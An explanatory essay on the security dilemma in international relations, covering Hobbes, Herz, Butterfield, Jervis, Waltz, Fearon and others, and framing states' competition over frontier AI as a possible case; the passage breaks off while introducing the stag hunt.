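# The security dilemma and AI: why states without a common authority treat each other's AI build-up as a threat

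## What is the security dilemma?

In international relations, the security dilemma is a situation in which a state's measures to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. A government that buys weapons, puts its forces on alert or signs an alliance may only want to protect itself, but its neighbors cannot be sure of that, so they arm too. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the result as a tightening spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

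The German-born political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described a very similar problem at about the same time. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed the idea into a fuller theory in the 1970s. Scholars have since used it to study the naval race before the First World War and the Cold War, and analysts now apply it to competition over artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China. When these scholars and analysts write that a state "fears" or "wants" something, they are using shorthand for what its leaders, officials and military planners believe and decide.

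### Anarchy and fear

The dilemma arises under anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. Governments still trade, negotiate and mostly keep their treaties under anarchy, but a threatened state has no police force to call. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares states with a person who fears crime. That person can bar the windows, avoid dark streets or move to a better neighborhood, and only criminals have reason to mind. States have far fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others.

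A common authority over states would be supranational, meaning that states must obey it. Most international bodies are intergovernmental, meaning that states act through them only by consent and can refuse to sign proposals. The European Union is a partial exception because member governments must apply many kinds of regulation even if they voted against them. No comparable body has authority over the great powers. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, identifies the lack of a supranational authority able to enforce binding agreements as the root of the security dilemma.

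In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for why the lack of a common authority matters. He imagined people living without one. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to come and take it, and whoever takes it must then fear the next invader. The result is distrust, which Hobbes called "diffidence". He thought the most reasonable response was "anticipation", which means mastering others, by force or trickery, until no one is left who could be a danger.

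In Hobbes's account, most people need not be greedy. He supposed that some enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they would not survive for long if they only defended themselves, so they too must expand their power. Hobbes listed competition for gain, diffidence (distrust of others), and glory as the three causes of quarrel, and the security dilemma is a theory about diffidence. His version assumes that a few real conquerors exist, so the fear has some basis, but suspecting that a neighbor might be one has the same effect as if it were true.

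Promises are a weak solution to the security dilemma. Hobbes thought that nothing "is more easily broken than a man's word" unless the speaker fears some penalty for breaking it, and that a person who gave up the means of self-protection while others kept theirs would only become prey. Political scientists now speak of a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise it may later gain by breaking. The problem gets worse over time because, as Jervis points out, leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to do so.

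Hobbes extended the argument to rulers, whom he saw "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He counted this as a kind of war even when nobody was fighting, just as a spell of bad weather includes the hours when it isn't raining. But because these rulers still protect their subjects' work and trade, he thought their posture does not lead to the misery of individuals without a government. Schools of international relations still dispute how much hostility anarchy produces among states. Shiping Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, argues that anarchy is necessary for the dilemma to arise but is not its direct cause.

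### Herz and Butterfield

Herz published *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, but he saw the nuclear standoff as only the extreme form of a problem as old as history. Groups that live side by side without "being organized into a higher unity" each have to worry that the others will attack or dominate them. Each therefore gathers power "to escape the impact of the power of others". This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

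Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, stresses that Herz traced the fear in the security dilemma to uncertainty about what others intend, not to a wicked human nature. Herz repeatedly used this point to separate his own realism from that of Hans Morgenthau, another German exile and the best-known realist of the period. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, quote Herz's 1951 book, which describes the issue at the base of social life as "kill or perish". Herz thought the condition itself was inescapable and wrote that, in a world of competing units, "none can ever feel entirely secure".

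Butterfield approached the subject as a historian. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture he gave at the University of Notre Dame and published in 1950, he observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins. Historians writing long afterwards often find that each side was half right, that one was too wilful and the other too proud, and that both were in "a terrible predicament". Ordinary greed and stubbornness are enough to cause such a conflict, even without a great criminal on either side.

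Butterfield took the argument further in his book *History and Human Relations* (1951), where he called the predicament an "irreducible dilemma". Booth and Wheeler trace this phrase to leaders' inability to enter into the "counter-fear" of other leaders. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful but cannot really feel how they look to another state, so it finds it hard to believe that the other state's alarm is genuine.

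Butterfield, then, traced the inescapable part of the dilemma to human nature. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), an essay on the website QOSHE, quotes passages in which he blamed the tragedy on "man's universal sin" and doubted that international conferences would change anything except "the locality and the setting". According to Nicholas Wheeler's *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz believed that leaders who understood the dilemma could moderate it. Herz also seriously considered collective security, a system in which all states act together against any aggressor. Stirk adds that Herz expected such a system to decay into rival blocs unless it included the whole world and violations stayed rare. Late in life, Herz lost much of his confidence that the United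 States would act on an understanding of the dilemma.

### How a spiral runs

Take two invented neighbors, Arland and Bressia. Each has ten army brigades, and neither government wants an inch of the other's land.

The security dilemma begins with uncertainty. Arland's ministers know their own intentions but can only guess at Bressia's. Booth and Wheeler call this the "other minds problem", and states make it harder by keeping secrets and sometimes by lying. Even if the ministers guess correctly, a later government in Bressia may have different intentions.

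So after a war breaks out elsewhere in the region, Arland raises two more brigades and buys a missile defense system. Its ministers see this as a precaution.

Bressia's planners then have to judge why Arland made the purchase. They can count the brigades, but the equipment does not reveal its purpose, because defenses also help a state that plans to attack. Booth and Wheeler cite the long-standing suspicion among Russian and Chinese strategists that American missile defenses, which Washington justified as protection against states such as Iran and North Korea, could one day support a disarming nuclear strike. Wrongly suspecting Arland would waste money and sour relations, but wrongly trusting it could expose Bressia to coercion or invasion. Planners who weigh those outcomes tend to follow a rule stated in 1993 by Barry Posen, an American security scholar, that states "must assume the worst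 because the worst is possible".

Bressia responds by raising three brigades, buying long-range rockets and signing a defense pact with a country on Arland's far side. Its leaders see this as clearly a reaction to what Arland did.

Arland's ministers take the response as proof that Bressia is hostile. They know that their two brigades threatened nobody and assume that Bressia knows it too, so they conclude that Bressia did not act out of fear and must want the rockets for something else. Officials who had urged caution about Bressia now seem to have been right, and Arland raises three more brigades. A year later each side has fifteen. Although nobody in either capital lied or wanted a war, both sides have spent heavily, the balance between them is the same as when each had ten brigades, and each now faces a larger and more suspicious army across its border.

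Booth and Wheeler reserve the term "security paradox" for the outcome in which two parties who seek only safety end up less safe. The dilemma itself comes earlier, when a party must decide how to interpret the other's move and how to respond without knowing the other's motives. Goodwill on both sides does not always prevent the paradox. Jervis notes that if each army feels safe only when it is larger than the other, an agreement in principle not to seek an advantage is an illusion.

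Real cases are rarely as clear as that of Arland and Bressia. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a strong fleet, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat that the Germans could see the Royal Navy posed to their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

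### Two explanations of conflict, and two remedies

The story of Arland and Bressia follows what Jervis called the spiral model, in which states that want only security come into conflict because they fear each other. He contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which conflict occurs because others failed to discourage an aggressor. The models differ in whether they assume the other state is security-seeking or greedy. A security-seeking state would not attack or expand if it were sure of its own safety, while a greedy state, which scholars also call revisionist, would expand anyway.

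Each model has its own remedy, and the remedy for one does harm in the other.

| | If the other state is security-seeking | If the other state is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** (more arms, threats, refusal to concede) | Its leaders see proof of hostility and arm further | Its leaders find expansion too costly and hold back |
| **Reassurance** (restraint, concessions, a defensive posture) | Its leaders have less to fear and can relax | Its leaders take the gain and press for more |

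The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, as Glaser (2024) says in *Fear Factor* when discussing American policy toward China and Russia. Dealing with an insecure state is more complicated, because it is frightened by the same arms and resolve that would stop an aggressor.

Britain faced this choice in the mid-1930s, when its government did not know what the new Nazi regime wanted. It could confront German rearmament and perhaps strengthen the nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had already provoked, or it could accept the rearmament and risk falling behind. Hitler's Germany turned out to be greedy, and reassurance gave it time to arm. The Korean War also fits the deterrence model in one respect, because a clearer American commitment beforehand might have stopped Stalin from authorizing the North Korean attack of 1950. Western leaders took the attack as a sign that he would run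 high risks to expand, but Jervis writes that later evidence indicates he authorized it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist.

A state's behavior seldom shows whether it is driven by hope of gain or fear of loss, because either can produce the same hostile act. This makes it hard for other states' leaders to choose a remedy. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how further questions about a state's motives can change the diagnosis. Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks offensive. But on Jervis's reading, he cared about Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to shore up the East German regime, which are defensive aims. Historians with access to archives still disagree about the Cold War as a whole. Tang calls its first years, from about 1944 to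 1948, a classic spiral but not a security dilemma, because he regards Stalin's Soviet Union as malign. So escalating hostility on both sides does not by itself show that both wanted only safety.

Some states fit neither column of the table well. Japanese leaders in the 1930s sought control of raw materials in China and Southeast Asia because they expected a war with the West and wanted to be self-sufficient in it. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis treats this as a search for security that produced a real clash of goals, which better understanding might not have resolved. Making concessions to a state that feels safe only if it controls its neighbors' territory can be as dangerous as appeasing a conqueror.

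Governments therefore try to combine the remedies. They can adopt forces that are plainly defensive, make offers that would do them little harm if the other side cheated, and show that they will respond in kind to both friendship and hostility. According to Jervis, how far they can do this depends on two variables: how easy attack is compared with defense, and how well other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

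### What states are now building up

The build-up of artificial intelligence has revived these questions. Companies, most of the leading ones American or Chinese, are competing to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train and run these models, they need compute, or computing power, which comes chiefly from specialized chips in data centers. Armed forces are adopting AI to sift surveillance images, suggest targets, steer drones and find weaknesses in software. Some companies also openly aim to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of SI may mean only the models already on sale.

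## Does the absence of a world government make states adversaries?

Some scholars of international relations would expect the AI build-up to set the United States and China against each other whatever their governments wanted, simply because no authority stands above them both. On this view, the international system is adversarial by nature. The argument for it has four premises:

1. No authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements.
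2. States have the means to harm one another.
3. No state can be certain what other states intend, now or in the future.
4. Every state wants to survive.

By this argument, each state has to treat the others as adversaries. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz published its best-known version in 1979. *Notes on Waltz*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares his style of theory with that of Hobbes, who also drew a large conclusion from a few modest premises.

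The premises show only that other states could be dangerous, not that any state is hostile. A government can respond to a possible danger by arming, negotiating or just keeping watch. To conclude that states are adversaries, the argument needs a further claim about how they respond, and the main schools of thought disagree about that claim.

| School | What it does with the premises | What it concludes |
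|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Accepts all four | States compete for security, and wars recur |
| Offensive realism | Accepts all four and adds that a state can never know how much power is enough | Great powers seek as much power as they can safely get |
| Defensive realism | Accepts all four but denies that an uncertain state should assume the worst | Sometimes a state is safest if it cooperates |
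| Constructivism | Accepts that there is no enforcer but holds that states learn whom to fear from how others treat them | States can become enemies, rivals or friends |
| English School | Accepts that there is no enforcer but denies that states therefore live without common rules | States form a society, though a fragile one |

### Structural and offensive realism

Waltz (1988) argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that a state of war, in Hobbes's sense of a standing risk of fighting, would exist even if every state sought only its own safety. Earlier realists such as Morgenthau had instead traced the struggle for power largely to a human desire for it.

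As evidence, Waltz points out that tribes, small principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all gone to war, under very different economies and ideologies. Historians have blamed the First World War on two closely balanced alliances, and the Second on the failure of threatened states to form an alliance. Waltz reasoned that if the apparent causes vary so much while war keeps recurring, part of the explanation must be something constant, which he identified as anarchy, the absence of a common authority.

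Anarchy alone cannot explain why one decade is peaceful and the next is not, because it is present in both. Waltz's theory explains why wars recur over the centuries, but he accepted that explaining a particular war requires looking at the states and circumstances involved.

Waltz explained why some periods are more dangerous than others by looking at the number of great powers. When several powers are about equally strong, each depends heavily on its allies. Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war in 1914 because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. When there are only two great powers, they depend less on their allies and can restrain them, as the United States did when it opposed the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956. Waltz thought the second arrangement was safer because two great powers, though they may overreact to each other, are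 less likely to end up in a major war by misjudging who will fight.

Waltz thought that sensible leaders try to have a suitable amount of power, not always more. Weakness may invite an attack, but great strength can frighten other states into arming and joining forces. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, another American political scientist, writes that Waltz expected states to aim for somewhat more power than their potential rivals.

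Mearsheimer removes that limit in his own theory, offensive realism, which he set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes the four premises above and a fifth, that great powers think rationally about how to survive. A great power cannot tell how large a lead it will need, especially since its rivals may be much stronger in twenty years, so it is safest when it is too strong for anyone to challenge. Oceans make it nearly impossible to dominate the whole world, so the practical goal is to dominate one's own region and keep any other power from dominating another. Mearsheimer does not expect great powers to attack constantly, because they consider the likely losses and wait for a good opportunity.

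Mearsheimer's favorite example is the United States, which became the dominant power in the Americas during the nineteenth century and has been very secure there ever since. His critics point to Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which all tried to dominate their regions and provoked coalitions that defeated them. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that under anarchy, this kind of aggression hurts the aggressor more often than it helps. Conquered populations also resist, which reduces the gains from expansion even when it succeeds. Waltz and Mearsheimer start from nearly the same premises but give opposite advice about how much power to seek, because they disagree about whether expansion benefits the state that attempts it, a question the premises do not settle.

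### Defensive realism and the question of greed

Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, is a defensive realist. Defensive realists hold that anarchy usually gives states more reason for restraint than for expansion, and many scholars count Waltz among them. In "Realists as Optimists" (1994–95), Glaser argued that cooperation can itself be a form of self-help. A state that would probably lose an arms race, or whose new weapons would scare its rival into a more dangerous posture, is safer if both sides accept a limit, even though neither trusts the other and no authority enforces the agreement. Restraint can also be evidence of a state's motives, because a greedy state has more to lose by giving up the means to attack.

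Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that anarchy is constant, but the appeal of cooperation and the probability of war vary a great deal. He also rejects the rule that states must assume the worst. A state that has learned nothing new about its neighbor has no reason to think worse of it than before. Assuming the worst also leads to policies that provoke the neighbor.

But rational states can still come to fear each other more. Glaser draws here on Andrew Kydd's game-theory work on spirals. In the invented case of Arland and Bressia, Bressia's planners might think it possible that Arland already felt safe before it raised its two new brigades. A state that felt safe would have had little defensive reason to raise them. The brigades would therefore be some evidence that Arland is greedy, and Bressia would reasonably worry more, even though Arland was in fact afraid.

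The American political scientist Randall Schweller thought that realists of this kind had left out the greedy states that cause the trouble. In a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?", he argued that the dilemma disappears whether or not such states exist. In his view, if every state sought only security, none would have anything to fear or any reason to arm. If one of them is greedy, the others are right to fear it, and the result is ordinary aggression and defense.

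Defenders of the idea reply that a state can be afraid simply because it cannot rule out that a neighbor is greedy or will become so. Two peaceful states can also alarm each other while a greedy third state exists elsewhere.

This answers Schweller's claim that there would be no dilemma, but he is still partly right. How afraid a state should be depends on how likely the others are to be greedy. Governments judge that likelihood from the history and behavior of actual states, such as the conquests of Nazi Germany, and can't infer it from anarchy alone.

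### How states learn to be enemies or friends

Alexander Wendt is the best-known advocate of constructivism, a school that studies how shared ideas shape what states want. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) argues that Waltz moved without justification from the claim that wars occur because nothing prevents them to writing as though war might break out at any moment. The first claim makes anarchy a permissive cause, which allows war without bringing it about. According to Wendt, war may still be extremely unlikely.

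Wendt imagines two actors, "ego" and "alter", who meet for the first time. Both want to survive, but neither desires conquest. Ego makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating or laying down its weapons. Alter has to guess what the gesture means, partly from how it looks and partly from what alter would have meant by it. Alter then responds, and ego has to interpret the response. After one exchange, each has a tentative idea of what to expect from the other. If the exchanges continue in the same way, these expectations become firmer, and each actor comes to see itself as the other's enemy or partner. Wendt illustrates this with visitors from another planet. If a thousand spaceships arrived and destroyed New York, people would prepare for war. If a single ship came with an apparent message of peace, they would stay alert but probably try to reassure the visitors.

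In Wendt's account, relations between states can settle into three patterns:

- In a competitive system, each state sees another's gain as its own loss.
- In an individualistic system, states look after themselves but don't much mind how well others do.
- In a cooperative system, each state treats the security of the others as partly its own responsibility.

All three are possible without a world government. How threatening a state finds another's weapons also depends on the relationship between them. American military power worries Cuba more than it worries Canada, and during the Cold War, Soviet missiles alarmed the United States more than British ones did.

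Wendt accepts that a single greedy state, or predator, can force its neighbors to arm, because no common authority protects them. But the effect depends on when the predator appears. Its potential victims will struggle to form an alliance if they already distrust one another, but if they have come to see their security as shared, they will defend whichever of them it attacks and may defeat it. Some predators learned their behavior from being victims themselves, and reassurance might change them.

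Wendt argues that states need not always act on worst-case assumptions, because society would be impossible if people did. This argument is weak because people can usually call the police and states cannot. He also admits that distrust is hard to undo once established. So his account shows that anarchy did not have to produce rivals, but it is less useful for two states that already are rivals.

Hedley Bull, a scholar of the English School, which studies the rules and customs that states share, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that states form a society when they recognize some common interests and consider themselves bound by common rules. States protect foreign diplomats, keep most treaties and usually respect borders, though nobody forces them to. Bull named five institutions that maintain order among states: the balance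 of power, international law, diplomacy, the management of affairs by the great powers, and war. He included war because states sometimes fight to enforce rules or to stop one state from dominating the rest.

Bull also rejected the comparison between states and people without a government. States are harder to destroy in a single blow than Hobbes's individuals, although nuclear weapons have narrowed that difference. Some states are also so much stronger than others that a weak one poses little threat to them. Bull saw the order in the society of states as imperfect and precarious, and he did not expect it always to keep the peace. But his argument does show that states can have rules without a common government.

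### Why rational states fight

States can be adversaries for decades without fighting, so explaining why they are rivals does not explain why they go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree on a similar settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what prevents such agreements.

He gives the example of two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. A fight wins each player $50 on average, which leaves $30 after the $20 cost. Any split that gives both players more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

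More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to its rival B, measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. Both will then prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Even under anarchy, this range exists whenever war causes losses, the states can divide the thing in dispute, and they do not enjoy gambling. Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may well foster arms races and competition for territory, but argues that it does not by itself explain why states would fight instead of bargaining. He finds two convincing explanations for war between rational states.

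One explanation for war is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war with Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it, so Russia refused to compromise. Fearon acknowledges a limit to this explanation, as he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win.

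The other explanation is a commitment problem, which can lead to war even if both states understand each other's motives perfectly. Fearon describes three forms of it:

**A large advantage from striking first can prevent a peaceful settlement.** In the $100 game, suppose that whoever attacked first had an 80 percent chance of winning. Attacking first would then be worth $60 to either player, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much. They would still prefer a peaceful split to a fight, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that advantages this large have caused many wars. He thinks smaller ones make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

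When power is shifting, a declining state may fight now because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10 in total, 1 this year and 9 in later years. War would cost each of them 2. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only 30 percent from next year on, so fighting now is worth 5 to it. A permanent split that gave it 6 and its rival 4 would be better for both. But next year the rising state will be able to demand nearly everything, because war will then be worth only 1 to the declining state. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's value, the declining state could count on no more than about 1.9, so it attacks. In Fearon's model this happens when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − *δ*)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *b* is the declining state's cost of war,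 and *δ* is the weight it gives to next year relative to this year, which is 0.9 in the example.

Territory can itself be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and he invaded.

Fearon thinks that fear of a shift in power has mattered more in practice than the advantage of striking first. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing strength. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon still sees the fear of decline as one of several causes of the war, because Germany's leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

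Anarchy therefore has a narrower role. Hidden information causes costly disputes even where there is a government. Unions and employers, for example, bluff about how long they can hold out, and strikes follow, though the law stops them from settling the matter by force. Anarchy is most clearly to blame for commitment problems, since an authority that could enforce treaties, such as the world state some writers propose, would make a rising power's promises believable. But these problems also require a shift in power, a first-strike advantage or strategic territory, and many pairs of states face none of these conditions. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

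### Armed neighbors at peace

The absence of a world government does not by itself make states adversaries, since some neighbors do not prepare for war with each other. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but Germany now has no plans to defend itself against the nuclear weapons France has had since 1960. Political scientists call such a group of states a security community, meaning its members no longer expect to settle their disputes by force.

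The United States and Canada have also been at peace since 1815, when Canada was still a group of British colonies. When President Donald Trump said repeatedly in 2025 that Canada should become an American state, Canadians had no world police force to turn to. Their safety has depended on American restraint and on whatever would deter an attack.

Realists can explain some of this peace. Western European governments shared a Soviet enemy and relied on American protection, so they had less reason to fear one another. Wendt asked in 1992 whether old insecurities would return among the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, once the Soviet threat had gone. More than thirty years later, most of them still do not arm against each other. But the United States also kept forces in Europe, so this does not show that the peace would have lasted without American protection. Greece and Turkey,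 which joined NATO in 1952, do arm against each other. France and Germany are in the same alliance and under the same anarchy, so something else must explain the difference, such as Greece and Turkey's unresolved disputes over Cyprus and the Aegean Sea.

These cases do not refute Waltz, because he never claimed to predict which states would fight. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he insisted that only a change of the international system itself would make his theory obsolete, and that changes in weapons or in the number of great powers would not be enough. This makes the theory hard to refute, but also of little use for judging whether two particular states must be adversaries.

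### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union looks like the best evidence that anarchy makes states enemies. Jervis tested the theory of the security dilemma on this rivalry after some Soviet archives had opened. If the theory was right, both sides should have wanted mainly to defend what they had, regretted the hostility, and welcomed ways to reduce it. The main obstacle to a settlement should have been each side's fear that the other would exploit it.

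The Soviet side largely failed this test. Stalin probed for gains in Iran and Turkey and held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis doubts that anything could have made him feel safe, short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe and Soviet influence over much of the continent. His successors were less extreme, but they did not aim to keep things as they were, because they believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 that the two countries compete without harming each other's vital interests, Khrushchev replied that nobody could stop the spread of an idea.

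American leaders would gladly have kept the existing order, but they thought this was impossible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. As Jervis puts it, fear led the United States to seek gains. He calls this a "deep" security dilemma, and better communication would not have solved it. In such a dilemma, both sides may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but their beliefs, new technology or events beyond their control prevent them from achieving it.

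Some parts of the Cold War fit the ordinary theory better. From the mid-1960s, both governments pursued nuclear weapons more out of fear of falling behind than to gain political advantage. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be and was organized for attack. This frightened Western governments into preparing more nuclear options, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union. Yet Jervis sees no sign that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950. In the Cuban missile crisis, fear also made both leaders more careful, which the theory does not predict. Neither pressed the other as hard as he could have.

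Jervis concludes that the Cold War was fundamentally a clash of social systems, with elements of a security dilemma. He also questions whether the United States and the Soviet Union were bound to be enemies because they were the only great powers. Their dominance came partly from decisions to arm and gather allies, made after they had become hostile. The end of the Cold War supports his conclusion, because hostility faded after Mikhail Gorbachev stopped believing that international politics was a class struggle, even though no authority above the two states had appeared.

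### What follows from anarchy alone

The absence of a world government gives every state a reason for caution. But it affects Canada as much as Cuba, so it cannot explain why Canada is a partner of the United States and Cuba is an adversary.

The absence of a world government makes states adversaries when it is combined with another condition. This may be a record of hostile acts, evidence of greed, a real clash of aims, or a situation that rewards whoever strikes first or acts before the balance of power shifts. Each of these can make fear reasonable, and governments can change some of them without creating an authority above themselves.

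## When is the dilemma severe, and when is it mild?

Given the dangers of anarchy, Jervis asked in his 1978 article, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer, like Bull's, was that states are harder to destroy than people. A state has to react to the first ambiguous sign if a mistake could destroy it, but otherwise it can wait to see what its neighbors do.

Britain and Austria both lived under anarchy after the Napoleonic Wars, but only Austria had to threaten or harm others to protect itself. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could ignore small wars on the Continent and wait until a would-be conqueror's intentions were clear before stopping him. Austria had strong powers on every side, and a revolution next door could spread to its own subjects. Its foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states, a right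 the British rejected.

Jervis singled out two variables, the offense–defense balance and distinguishability. The offense–defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Distinguishability is how well others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

### The offense–defense balance

Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This advantage affects arms races and crises differently.

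The severity of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose Arland raises two brigades, and defending is so much easier than attacking that Bressia needs only one to be as safe as before. Arland then needs half a brigade in reply, Bressia a quarter, and so on. The additions shrink toward zero, and the two sides add four brigades between them. If each side instead needs one and a half brigades to offset one, the additions run 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 and keep growing. In general, if each addition is *r* times the size of the last, a race that starts with an addition of *x* brigades adds *x*/(1 − *r*) in total when *r* is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise.

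In a crisis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether existing forces do better by striking first or by waiting. If striking first is better, each government has to worry that the other is about to attack, and that the other fears the same of it. Even Bismarck, who had once compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, thought it foolish for a government that considered war inevitable to let the enemy choose the moment. If waiting is better, a frightened state strengthens its defenses, and its neighbors can do the same without alarming anyone.

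Geography and technology are the main influences on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Attackers usually have to cross open ground while defenders fire from cover, so oceans, mountains and wide rivers help the defender by making the crossing harder. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan's lack of railroads because Russia could not move its larger forces across the country without them. Russia built its own railroads to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which would have slowed an invader's trains. Technology has shifted the advantage back and forth. Medieval fortresses became increasingly hard to take until firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century.

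Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because no state can defend its cities against them. But a state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker in retaliation. When two states both have this capability, neither gains by striking first. Jervis therefore treats this situation as equivalent to a strong advantage for defense.

### Distinguishability

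A state whose defenses are useless for attack can make itself safer without making anyone else less safe. Jervis thinks that an advantage for defense only eases the dilemma, but that a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly abolishes it. Security-seeking states can then recognize one another by what they buy. A greedy state has to build offensive weapons before it can attack, which gives its neighbors warning. Governments can also agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack.

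Mobility is one rough test of whether a weapon or force is offensive or defensive. A fort or a fixed gun can keep an army out but cannot occupy a neighbor's land, and a citizen militia may fight well only on its home soil. Weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive.

Governments infer each other's intentions from what they build. In January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any group of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right to be suspicious, but the same reasoning can mislead. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan to 60 percent as many heavy cruisers as it had itself, while Japan wanted 70 percent. The Japanese spokesman said his people would think the Americans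 wanted to keep the option of attacking.

### Four worlds

Together, the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | 1. Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it | 2. A milder dilemma. Most periods of history |
| **Others can tell them apart** | 3. No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Nuclear missile submarines that an enemy could easily find | 4. Doubly stable. Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons |

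In Jervis's first world, a state that wants only safety buys the same weapons as an aggressor and may have to attack to protect what it has. Arms races are likely, and crises easily turn into wars. No period fits this description completely, but he thinks the years before the First World War came close.

The second world is the most common because attacking is usually harder than defending, and because states seldom rely on fortifications alone. They add armies and mobile guns, which could also support an attack. A government therefore cannot tell its neighbor's intentions from the kind of weapons the neighbor buys, though the quantity gives some evidence. But because defending is easier, the government can take its time to react, and may be safe with fewer arms than its rival.

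Jervis had to invent an example for the third world. Suppose that two nuclear powers keep their missiles on submarines and that both have become very good at finding submarines. The missiles are for retaliation, while submarine-hunting equipment would help a state disarm its rival. A state could show restraint by not buying that equipment. But a state that knew it would never attack might think the equipment was harmless in its own hands, buy it as insurance, and frighten the other side.

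If nobody can find the submarines, the example belongs to the fourth world. Each side can build as many missiles as it likes without threatening the other side's missiles. Governments have sometimes tried to create these conditions by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, and the American fleet lacked secure bases for an attack on Japan. The agreement eased the dilemma for about a decade, though it could not have survived Japan's later decision to expand into Southeast Asia.

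### How much trust does restraint need?

Analysts can use game theory to calculate how these conditions change a government's choice. In the stag hunt, a game that comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag, but will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

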